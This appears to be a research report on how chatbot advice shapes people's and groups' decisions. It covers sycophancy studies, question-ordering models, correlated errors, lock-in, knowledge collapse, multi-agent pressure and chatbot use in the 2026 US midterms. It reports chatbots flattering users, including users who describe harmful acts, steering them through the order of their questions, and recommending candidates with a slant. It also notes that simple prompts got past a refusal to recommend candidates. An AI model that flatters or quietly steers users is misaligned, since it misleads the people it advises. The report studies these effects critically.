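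Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Others who measure it still find a good deal. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises follow-up experiments in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships. Sharma and colleagues add that such advice made people less willing to repair a conflict.

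Maier and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison with human advice relied mostly on Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own donation experiment, the chatbot still affirmed users far more often than human advisers did, but both rarely disagreed openly (in none of the chatbot's conversations and 3% of the human ones). Participants also considered an adviser less manipulative the more it agreed with them (a correlation of about −0.4 for both kinds of adviser). Agreement may thus make people less wary, although donations in that experiment did not differ significantly.

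Evidence on whether flattery makes people follow advice is mixed. In the British trial, a model's overall sycophancy was unrelated to how often people followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis linked flattery specifically to people following it more often. Reducing sycophancy may also make advice worse in other ways. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

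Tappin (2026) objects more broadly, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, that comparing a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one does not show whether chatbots harm people, because that depends on whom they would otherwise have asked. A sister who always takes your side may be just as flattering. He is right about overall harm, but if a blunter and equally defensible reply would have led a user to apologise to her husband, the agreeable reply steered her, even if her sister would have done the same.

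### When the assistant asks the questions

Chatbots increasingly ask users questions before answering. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the choice of questions can determine the outcome for a user, even though the recommendation depends on her replies.

In their model, a user does not yet know how much she would like each option. When the assistant divides the options into groups, she can judge only the average appeal of each group, and she picks the group with the highest average. Suppose a member of the cooperative would value selling at 10, repairing at 6, renting out the ground floor at 3 and doing nothing at 1. The assistant asks, "Would you like to repair, or look at something else?" The other three options average

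(10 + 3 + 1) / 3 ≈ 4.7,

so she chooses repair. If it had asked first about selling, she would have compared 10 with an average of 3.3 and chosen to sell. Neither question contains a false statement, and at no step does she regret her previous choice.

In the model, no series of questions can lead her to an option worth less to her than the average of all four, which here is 5, so she will never end up renting out the ground floor. An assistant that does not know her tastes has even less power to steer her. Any fixed plan of questions fails badly with some users. The best random plan guarantees the assistant only 1/(n − 1) of what it could gain if it fully knew the user's tastes, where n is the number of options. With four options, that is a third. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations would presumably come closer to full knowledge.

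This is theory, and it assumes that the user can't ask about a particular option, such as selling. A board that already knows its main options can do that, but someone asking about treatments for a disease she has just heard of probably can't.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how real people react to clarifying questions. Its 180 participants made everyday choices, such as which smart lock to buy, with requirements that the recommendation had to meet. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement. One recommended lock, for example, would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

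| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but did not report more trust in it. They missed errors more often on topics it had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such an error and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exchanging questions and answers makes people feel understood, so checking seems less necessary.

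Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant's answers fit people's preferences better after the questions. But that better fit does not explain why people overlooked more errors on the topics they had just discussed. Nobody had to use the lock, and people may read more carefully when spending their own money.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users went along with fewer than half of a chatbot's attempts to direct a conversation. Users followed in 18.3% of turns and did not in 24.6%, while the chatbot made no attempt in the other 57.1%. Newer models tried to direct the conversation more often, and a larger share of users went along.

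### Choosing an adviser and feeling in control

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people want more from an adviser than agreement with what they already favour. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed each of them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation.

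For a participant who valued caring for others more than achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because it would show that she cared. Another recommended going because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself. Participants most often said they would ask the third kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite choice. It received 40% of selections, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and the choice those values favoured, and 29% for the one that matched only the choice.

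The questionnaire may have misjudged what some people wanted to do, since caring for a friend can support either option. Some participants may therefore have picked an adviser because they agreed with it. The experiment recorded whom people would ask but did not test whether the advice changed their decisions. If the result holds, it is encouraging for developers who want chatbots to challenge their users, but a slanted adviser might also win people over by arguing from values they already hold.

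People were more cautious when the AI had a larger role. When Park and colleagues described new tasks, participants turned down all three advisers 12% of the time if they would only consult one, 27% if it would draft a message and 38% if it would act for them. Caution about letting an AI act gives little protection against an adviser that influences the decision beforehand.

Ethnographers who studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore found that people consistently linked long-term use to having more control over their lives. These perceived gains often influenced how they used chatbots more than their doubts about accuracy or consistency did. The researchers caution that feeling more capable right away may not lead to lasting skills or material improvement.

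These accounts should count as evidence, because people know things about their own lives that a transcript does not contain. Someone who writes to her landlord with a chatbot's help has done something she might otherwise have put off for months. But feeling in control is poor evidence of whether a chatbot has steered someone. A member of the cooperative could feel equally well informed and in charge of her vote after reading either of the two replies about the building.

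## Groups whose members ask the same system, 2002 to 2026

When one person follows a chatbot's advice about a job or a marriage, it mostly affects her and the people close to her. When all the members of a group ask the same chatbot, their choices can become more alike. Suppose 40 members of the housing cooperative are undecided, and its chatbot picks at random, with equal odds, between a reply that favours repair and one that favours selling. If the members ask separately, about 20 read each reply and the effects nearly cancel out. If the board asks once and copies the reply into the notice, all 40 read the same reply, and it may decide the vote.

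Having members ask the system separately protects the group only if they get different answers, and they may not. Most of what researchers know about such groups comes from mathematical models, simulations and short experiments, and much less comes from real communities.

### A mistake that everyone shares

A correlated error is a mistake that many people share because they took it from the same source. Suppose 101 members vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether the roof will last another ten years. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

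Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 101. The Marquis de Condorcet described this advantage of majorities in 1785. On average about 61 members are right, and the number rarely falls as low as 50.

If all 101 members copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, because 101 copies of an answer contain no more information than one.

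If only m members copy the chatbot, the majority is right with probability

0.8 × P(at least 51 − m of the others are right) + 0.2 × P(at least 51 of the others are right).

With 20 copiers, the group needs 31 correct votes from the other 81 members when the chatbot is right, and it almost always gets them. When the chatbot is wrong, the group needs 51 correct votes from those members and gets them only about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87. With 40 copiers, 51 of the other 61 members would have to be right to outvote the copiers when the chatbot is wrong, which almost never happens.

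| Members who copy the chatbot | Average accuracy of a member | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

So 40 copiers out of 101 are enough to make the group about as unreliable as the chatbot. The copiers have no selfish reason to stop, because copying makes each of them right more often.

Copying can also help a group. If each member is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because the question is technical and the obvious answer is wrong, a majority of members answering independently is right only about 16% of the time, and copying the chatbot would be much more accurate. Real neighbours also talk to each other and read the same engineer's report, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the 98% is too high.

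Members don't have to copy an answer outright to share its error. Suppose they each estimate the repair bill, and their errors are independent and have the same variance σ² as the chatbot's. If everyone gives the chatbot's estimate a typical weight of 0.3, each member's own estimate becomes more accurate. But the variance of the error in the group's average rises from σ²/101 to

(0.7²/101 + 0.3²) σ² ≈ 0.095σ².

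The typical error of the average is then about three times what it was before anyone took advice, because averaging removes most of the members' own errors but none of the chatbot's.

The many-sources version of the neutral-tool objection depends on the sources making different mistakes, which different chatbots might do. If the members split evenly among three independent chatbots that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two of the chatbots are. That happens 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time.

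### When people want to agree

People may also give a shared answer extra weight because they know that others have seen it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analysed this using a model motivated by public announcements, such as those of central banks. In the model, everyone wants to choose a number close to both the truth and other people's choices.

Suppose each member of the cooperative must decide what repair budget to support. She wants a realistic figure, but she also wants it to be close to her neighbours' figures, because nobody will back a proposal far from everyone else's. She has read the chatbot's public estimate, y, in the notice and has a private estimate, x, perhaps from a builder she knows. The public estimate has precision a and the private one has precision b, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If she cared only about the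 truth, she would give the public estimate a weight of a/(a + b).

Let r, between 0 and 1, measure her wish to agree. Her best choice is then

(1 − r) × (her estimate of the truth) + r × (her estimate of the average choice).

If everyone else gives their private estimate a weight of k, her own best weight on hers is b(rk + 1 − r)/(a + b). In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so

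k = b(rk + 1 − r)/(a + b), which gives k = b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)).

The public estimate gets the remaining weight:

a/(a + b(1 − r)).

With a = b = 1 and r = 0.5, this weight is two thirds, compared with one half for someone who cares only about the truth. If the notice gives 60,000 and her builder says 40,000, she supports about 53,300 instead of 50,000.

She gives the notice extra weight because she knows what her neighbours read in it but not what their own builders told them. She therefore gives it a weight of three quarters when she guesses their average estimate, and seven eighths when she guesses what they think that average is. Each further step of guessing what others think reduces the weight she gives her own information.

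If two equally defensible estimates differ by 10,000, the choice between them would move the average budget by about 6,700 in this example, instead of 5,000. Nobody in the model defers blindly or reasons badly. The user-decides version of the objection is right that each member is free to ignore the notice, but she has a reason to use it because her neighbours will.

Morris and Shin drew a surprising conclusion, that making public information more precise can leave people with worse choices on average. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this happens in their model only if

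a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, which it reaches at r = 0.75. More precise public information can therefore make people worse off only if they care more about agreeing than about being right and the public information is less than an eighth as precise as each person's own. Svensson thought central banks' information was very unlikely to be that imprecise, because they spend far more on forecasting than any private firm or household. He also showed that when the two sources are equally precise, people are better off with the public information than without it. In the cooperative's example, a member's expected squared error is 1 with only her private estimate, 0.56 with the equilibrium weights and 0.5 with the ideal ones, so giving the notice too much weight increases her error much less than ignoring it would.

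In their reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions. They added that when people wish very strongly to agree, public information must be nearly as precise as private information to be better than none. They also noted that the original model treats the errors in public and private information as independent, which is wrong if a mistaken conventional wisdom has influenced both.

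Svensson's defence concerns how close each person's choice comes to the truth. A cooperative that sets its budget by averaging its members' figures needs an accurate average, and Morris and Shin had already worked out a version of that case. For n people, the best weight on the public estimate is then

a/(a + nb),

which is about 1% for 101 members and equally precise sources. Members who want to agree would give it 67%. As with votes, the gap is this large only if their private errors are independent.

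This theory has not yet been matched with data on chatbots. Nobody knows how large r is for a cooperative, a profession or a political party, and it probably varies with the decision, since a member choosing a paint colour for her kitchen, for example, has no need to agree with anyone.

### When the adviser learns from the people it advises

Morris and colleagues warned that a central bank that shapes what markets believe, and then studies markets for guidance, may see only its own views reflected back. A chatbot's developers could have a similar problem, because people write reports and posts based on the chatbot's answers, and developers train later models on such text and on users' ratings.

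*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. One AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The adviser combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with her own measurements. The people do not talk to each other.

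Everyone treats the adviser as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it. They therefore count their earlier beliefs twice. The adviser then learns these exaggerated beliefs, and the process repeats. The member who grew sure that the treasurer was hiding bills made the same mistake on her own.

Let λ₁ be how far the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ how far each person trusts the adviser. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of that. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to approach the truth if

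(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1,

and certain not to if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and one adviser, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold.

The product measures how much an old belief grows each time it passes from the people to the adviser and back. If the product is below 1, the belief weakens with each pass and new measurements eventually dominate. If it is above 1, the belief grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first rounds have a lasting effect. In simulations with a product of 1.1, every run settled on a false value. Qiu and colleagues call this lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and the alternatives disappear.

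The theorem does not determine how far from the truth the group will end up, and an early average of 100 honest measurements could be close. It also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data, would work against lock-in. They add that a large N does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

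They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also an authority that summarised those opinions and presented the summary as expert knowledge. On each of the four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the simulated people converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, they started out split, with an average near 0.5, and finished around 0.9.

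A simulation like this shows that the loop can produce convergence, but language models playing people may agree more readily than people do. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic. They say later simulations should include new evidence.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them from general to specific in a tree, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

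Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results were clearer on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with available data, though most of the other measures showed no clear change at one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that diversity fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

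Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. Something else may have changed around the same time, and OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations. A new version could also have reduced diversity by giving more uniform answers, even if it had learned nothing from its users. The data also cover only what people wrote about, which is a weak guide to what they believed, since a community could discuss fewer topics and still disagree about them.

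A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes chatbots' answers for some users, much like the one that rearranged search results. The experiment would have to run for a long time, since the loop they describe takes several generations of models.

### Knowledge that nobody passes on

A group can also lose knowledge without adopting any false belief. Andrew Peterson described this in the 2024 preprint *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to people over time or across generations of technology. It attributes the collapse to language models producing similar outputs and to people finding a chatbot or a search summary easier to use than alternatives such as a library.

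Suppose that of all the published advice for cooperatives with ageing buildings, 60% recommends repair, 30% selling, 8% renting out the ground floor and 2% merging with a neighbouring cooperative. A chatbot favours common answers by giving each one in proportion to the square of its frequency, so it recommends repair 79% of the time, selling 20%, renting 1.4% and merging 0.1%. If writers replace the old advice with text based on these answers, and a new chatbot trained on that text follows the same rule, it recommends repair 94% of the time and renting 0.03%. Very few cooperatives would then hear of renting, even though it might be the best plan for some buildings.

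The example is exaggerated, because old books and websites remain. As Peterson noted, people may also seek out rarer knowledge if they think it worth the effort, whereas a model cannot choose its training data.

*RAG Collapse* (2026), which studies chatbots that retrieve documents containing their own earlier answers, points out that developers cannot fully prevent the narrowing by filtering AI-written text out of training data and search results. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write the article herself. Software that detects AI writing would not flag the article, even though the list came from the model. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results can cause a similar narrowing without AI, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

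In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a different cause, people no longer learning things for themselves. They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. The Stone Center's summary of the paper, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how stocks differ from government bonds and how much risk she can bear.

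In the model, people learn both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to what the community knows. AI gives them advice about their own situation, so they make less effort. Each person may make better decisions now, but the community gains less general knowledge for later decisions. For example, a member who asks AI about her kitchen instead of phoning three builders saves an afternoon, but her neighbours don't learn from her which builder was reliable.

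If people cut their effort sharply in response to AI, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge in the model can eventually vanish. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. The Stone Center summary draws a drastic policy from this result: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model.

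*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also doubts the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, and argues that politics and competition make deliberately imprecise AI mostly infeasible. It accepts the underlying problem, that people who learn for themselves benefit others who give nothing in return. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical people in each period and no overlapping generations. In a real community, older people can teach younger ones, and Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability.

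The two objections show that the size of the loss depends on quantities nobody has measured, not that the loss is small. The collapse is still only a result about a model economy.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, in which an AI pools what people believe. If the AI updates too quickly, no practical way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across many environments, but slower updating makes this possible. Several local systems trained on nearby or specialised data improve learning in every environment the paper considers, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. A chatbot trained on the records of housing cooperatives might therefore serve members better on housing than a single system for everyone, although this is again theory.

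### Reflection with an AI before a group discussion

An AI can also prepare people to talk to each other, for instance by asking them questions instead of supplying answers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition.

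Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral. Other participants answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone in the same discussion group had the same preparation.

Discussions scored higher after the chatbot than after the video (by 0.31 standard deviations) or the written exercise (by 0.27) on an index of how well people justified their views, respected others and looked for agreement. The benefit appeared in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand. The language model that had guided the reflection also scored the discussions. The researchers checked its scores against a second model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

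The chatbot affected when people changed their minds more than how much. During the preparation, 30.1% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who did the written exercise and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average total change was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and its direction did not differ either. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, which is reasonable for these three policies.

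Opinions within groups also moved closer together. During the discussion, the gap between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had used the chatbot, 0.45 in those that had done the written exercise and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. Each reduction was statistically significant, but this does not show that the reductions differ from one another. Whether convergence is good depends on why it happens. Members of a cooperative might agree because they have understood each other's finances, or because they all learned the same mistaken repair estimate.

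This evidence comes from real people talking to each other, unlike the models of lock-in and knowledge collapse. But the participants were strangers who met once in an online chat, and the chatbot was built not to give answers. Li and colleagues stress that ordinary commercial chatbots are designed to answer questions, so the result is weak evidence about a group that has spent a year asking a commercial chatbot for advice.

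### Asking several AIs

A careful user might try to restore independence by asking more than one chatbot. How much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. If n advisers make equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent advisers, and even a hundred of them would be worth slightly less than two.

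Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use panels of AI advisers. In their first study, 260 participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone with a given age, job and education earned more than $50,000. After making a first guess, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words.

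Advice from three AIs helped participants more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. All the models had learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped. Participants also had trouble combining the advice. When the five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

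Agreement among the AIs had a stronger effect than their number. When a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel, she was much more likely to give it up if the panel was unanimous:

| Task | Switched to the majority: unanimous panel | Switched to the majority: one AI dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: one AI dissented |
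|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Following a panel more often when it is unanimous can be sensible. If three independent advisers choose between two equally likely answers and each is right 70% of the time, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree. Three copies of one system would still be right only 70% of the time, though the user would see the same agreement. A single dissenting AI made people more willing to keep correct answers but less willing to accept good advice.

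In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied a situation closer to that of three copies of the same system. Their 127 British and American participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values in a group chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Some participants faced disagreement from all three agents throughout, and others from only one. For the rest, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it one at a time.

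On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence rose quickly. When the agents came to agree one by one, people's confidence rose later but ended higher than in the group with a single dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information has not changed. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

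Some participants resisted. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Consulting several AIs can therefore add pressure to conform without adding much independent information, but people don't always give in.

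Both experiments studied individuals who faced a panel that researchers had chosen, so they cannot show whether a community becomes more independent when its members use several chatbots. To judge how far to trust agreement among chatbots, a user would need to know where their answers came from. Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show when agents share tools, memory or sources and when they are reusing the same evidence. It would help the cooperative's members to know that three chatbots had all based their estimate of the repair bill on one property firm's blog.

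## Elections, owners and the attempt to write neutral answers, 2025 and 2026

Voters in a national election, like the members of the housing cooperative, may put the same question to the same few systems. In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot had once refused to discuss politics with him, according to NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*. Now it offered to investigate candidates by criteria he chose, but it did not offer to tell him how to vote. Johnson considered it "kind of a people pleaser" that would speak positively about whatever he leaned towards.

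According to AFP, the midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first US federal election in which millions of voters actively relied on AI for political information. Estimates of how many did so range from 8% of adults in a Pew Research Center survey to 40% in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in the survey questions. The figures may leave out people who only read the AI summaries above their search results.

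Many of these voters were wary. In the National Conference on Citizenship's survey, 60% of people had little or no trust in AI tools to be unbiased about candidates. In this report's terms, some of these voters relied on chatbots without deferring to them.

### Wrong deadlines

Most tests before the vote checked whether chatbots got their facts right. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises one such test by Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good. The group asked seven AI services questions that Google's autocomplete suggests about 63 close races, and collected more than 150,000 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required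 step.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic told NPR (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*) that IFPG had run part of its test through an API, the interface programmers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still refining them.

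Error rates varied widely in other tests. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found factual errors in nearly 40% of election answers from eight models. The Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan policy institute, found them in 32.5% of answers, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election. But States United's *AI and Elections* reports no factual errors in its 2026 retest of ChatGPT and Google's AI, although ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

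Researchers will find fewer mistakes if they ask chatbots for a polling date than if they ask for a candidate's biography, and long answers can contain more errors than short ones, so a single error rate for chatbots means little. It is more useful to look at errors a voter would act on. For example, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the real deadline was a week earlier.

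An answer like that is a mistake rather than steering, because no well-informed reviewer would defend it. It still counts against the version of the neutral-tool objection that says the user decides, since a voter who doesn't know the deadline has no reason to reject the wrong one. Mistakes could also favour one side if they affected some groups of voters more than others. IFPG got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of its voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

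### Chatbots that name a candidate

NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living and a conservative opposed to gun regulation. At first, every chatbot declined to recommend a candidate. NPR then wrote that the voter was in a hurry and wanted, for example, a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates. All except Gemini provided lists, and Claude named one candidate in each race.

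A defender of the user-decides version could fairly object that the reporters chose the criterion themselves. A chatbot that correctly identifies the most left-leaning candidate has answered a factual question, even if the user plans to vote for that candidate.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports on a Yale study in which people could ask chatbots whatever they liked about their state's Senate race. In October, about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly each consulted one of four systems. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended someone with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. When users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The researchers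 did not check whether the recommendations suited the users or leaned towards a party.

Researchers at Princeton University found far fewer recommendations when they audited ChatGPT just before the vote. They recruited 160 people in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through each person's own account. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, CITP Blog reports. Each request named a single priority, such as the cost of living, and the researchers recorded only the first reply. The Yale participants kept talking after the first reply, so an audit that sends one question at a time can miss recommendations that ordinary users get a few messages later.

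The Princeton team also asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user's past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. In 19% of comparisons, switching memory on shifted the rating by one point or more in that party's favour, and in 14% it shifted the rating by as much in the other direction. For Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican first fell from 56% without memory to 48% with it.

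The language models that rated these answers may lean to one side, so a score of zero does not reliably mean that an answer is neutral. Any such lean matters less when the same models compare two answers to the same question. That comparison comes close to measuring steering as this report defines it, but it covers only the answers, not what readers then believed or how they voted. The researchers also call their analysis preliminary.

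They repeated the audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 people and put the questions in the past tense, for example "Who should I have voted for?" CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Memory made no difference to how often this happened. Before the election, 78% of replies to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the end of the election or to the past tense, or whether losing that source changed its advice.

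### Opposite recommendations from two systems

Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. It gave them no option to decline and told them not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

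OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which had declined to answer the same question. Parikh said simple prompts could get past the refusal, and that the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. A forced choice probably exaggerates the slant of ordinary answers, because a model with a very slight lean toward one party's candidate in every race would pick that party every time.

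The models' first searches may be more relevant to ordinary use. GPT-6.1 Sol searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A voter who asks both models for a plain summary of the race could receive two accurate answers that cover different issues, as with the two replies about the cooperative's building.

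Chatbots can also err in ways that favour neither the left nor the right. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the national data protection authority warned people not to use them for voting advice. Erikson (2026) explains in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and ignored the middle ground. In a follow-up before the municipal elections of March 2026, the chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, perhaps because they had less information about the local parties.

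### How small effects add up

Suppose a share c of voters consult a system, and a net share s of them switch from one candidate to the other because of its answers. Every switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by

2 × c × s.

If 40% of voters consult the system and a net 2% of them switch, the margin moves by 2 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. In a race with 100,000 voters, a net 800 people would switch and the margin would change by 1,600 votes. With Pew's figure of 8% instead of 40%, the change would be about 0.3 points.

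The margin depends on the net shift, which is 2% if 5% of users switch one way and 3% the other. The Princeton results suggest that memory pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, which could leave the margin almost unchanged while making each side surer of itself. Rival systems with opposite slants can also cancel out, as the many-sources version of the objection holds, but only to the extent that they have equal numbers of users. If 25% of voters use a system that moves a net 2% of them towards the Democrats, and 15% use one that moves a net 2% towards the Republicans, the margin still shifts by 0.4 points towards the Democrats.

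The 2% is an assumption. None of the midterm studies measured whether answers changed anyone's vote, and no published study has shown a net switch of this size in a real election. Chatbots in the persuasion trials moved attitudes by much more, but researchers had told them to persuade. An effect of 2% would also be hard to detect. If researchers randomly gave voters one of two differently slanted systems and compared only their final votes, they would need almost 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

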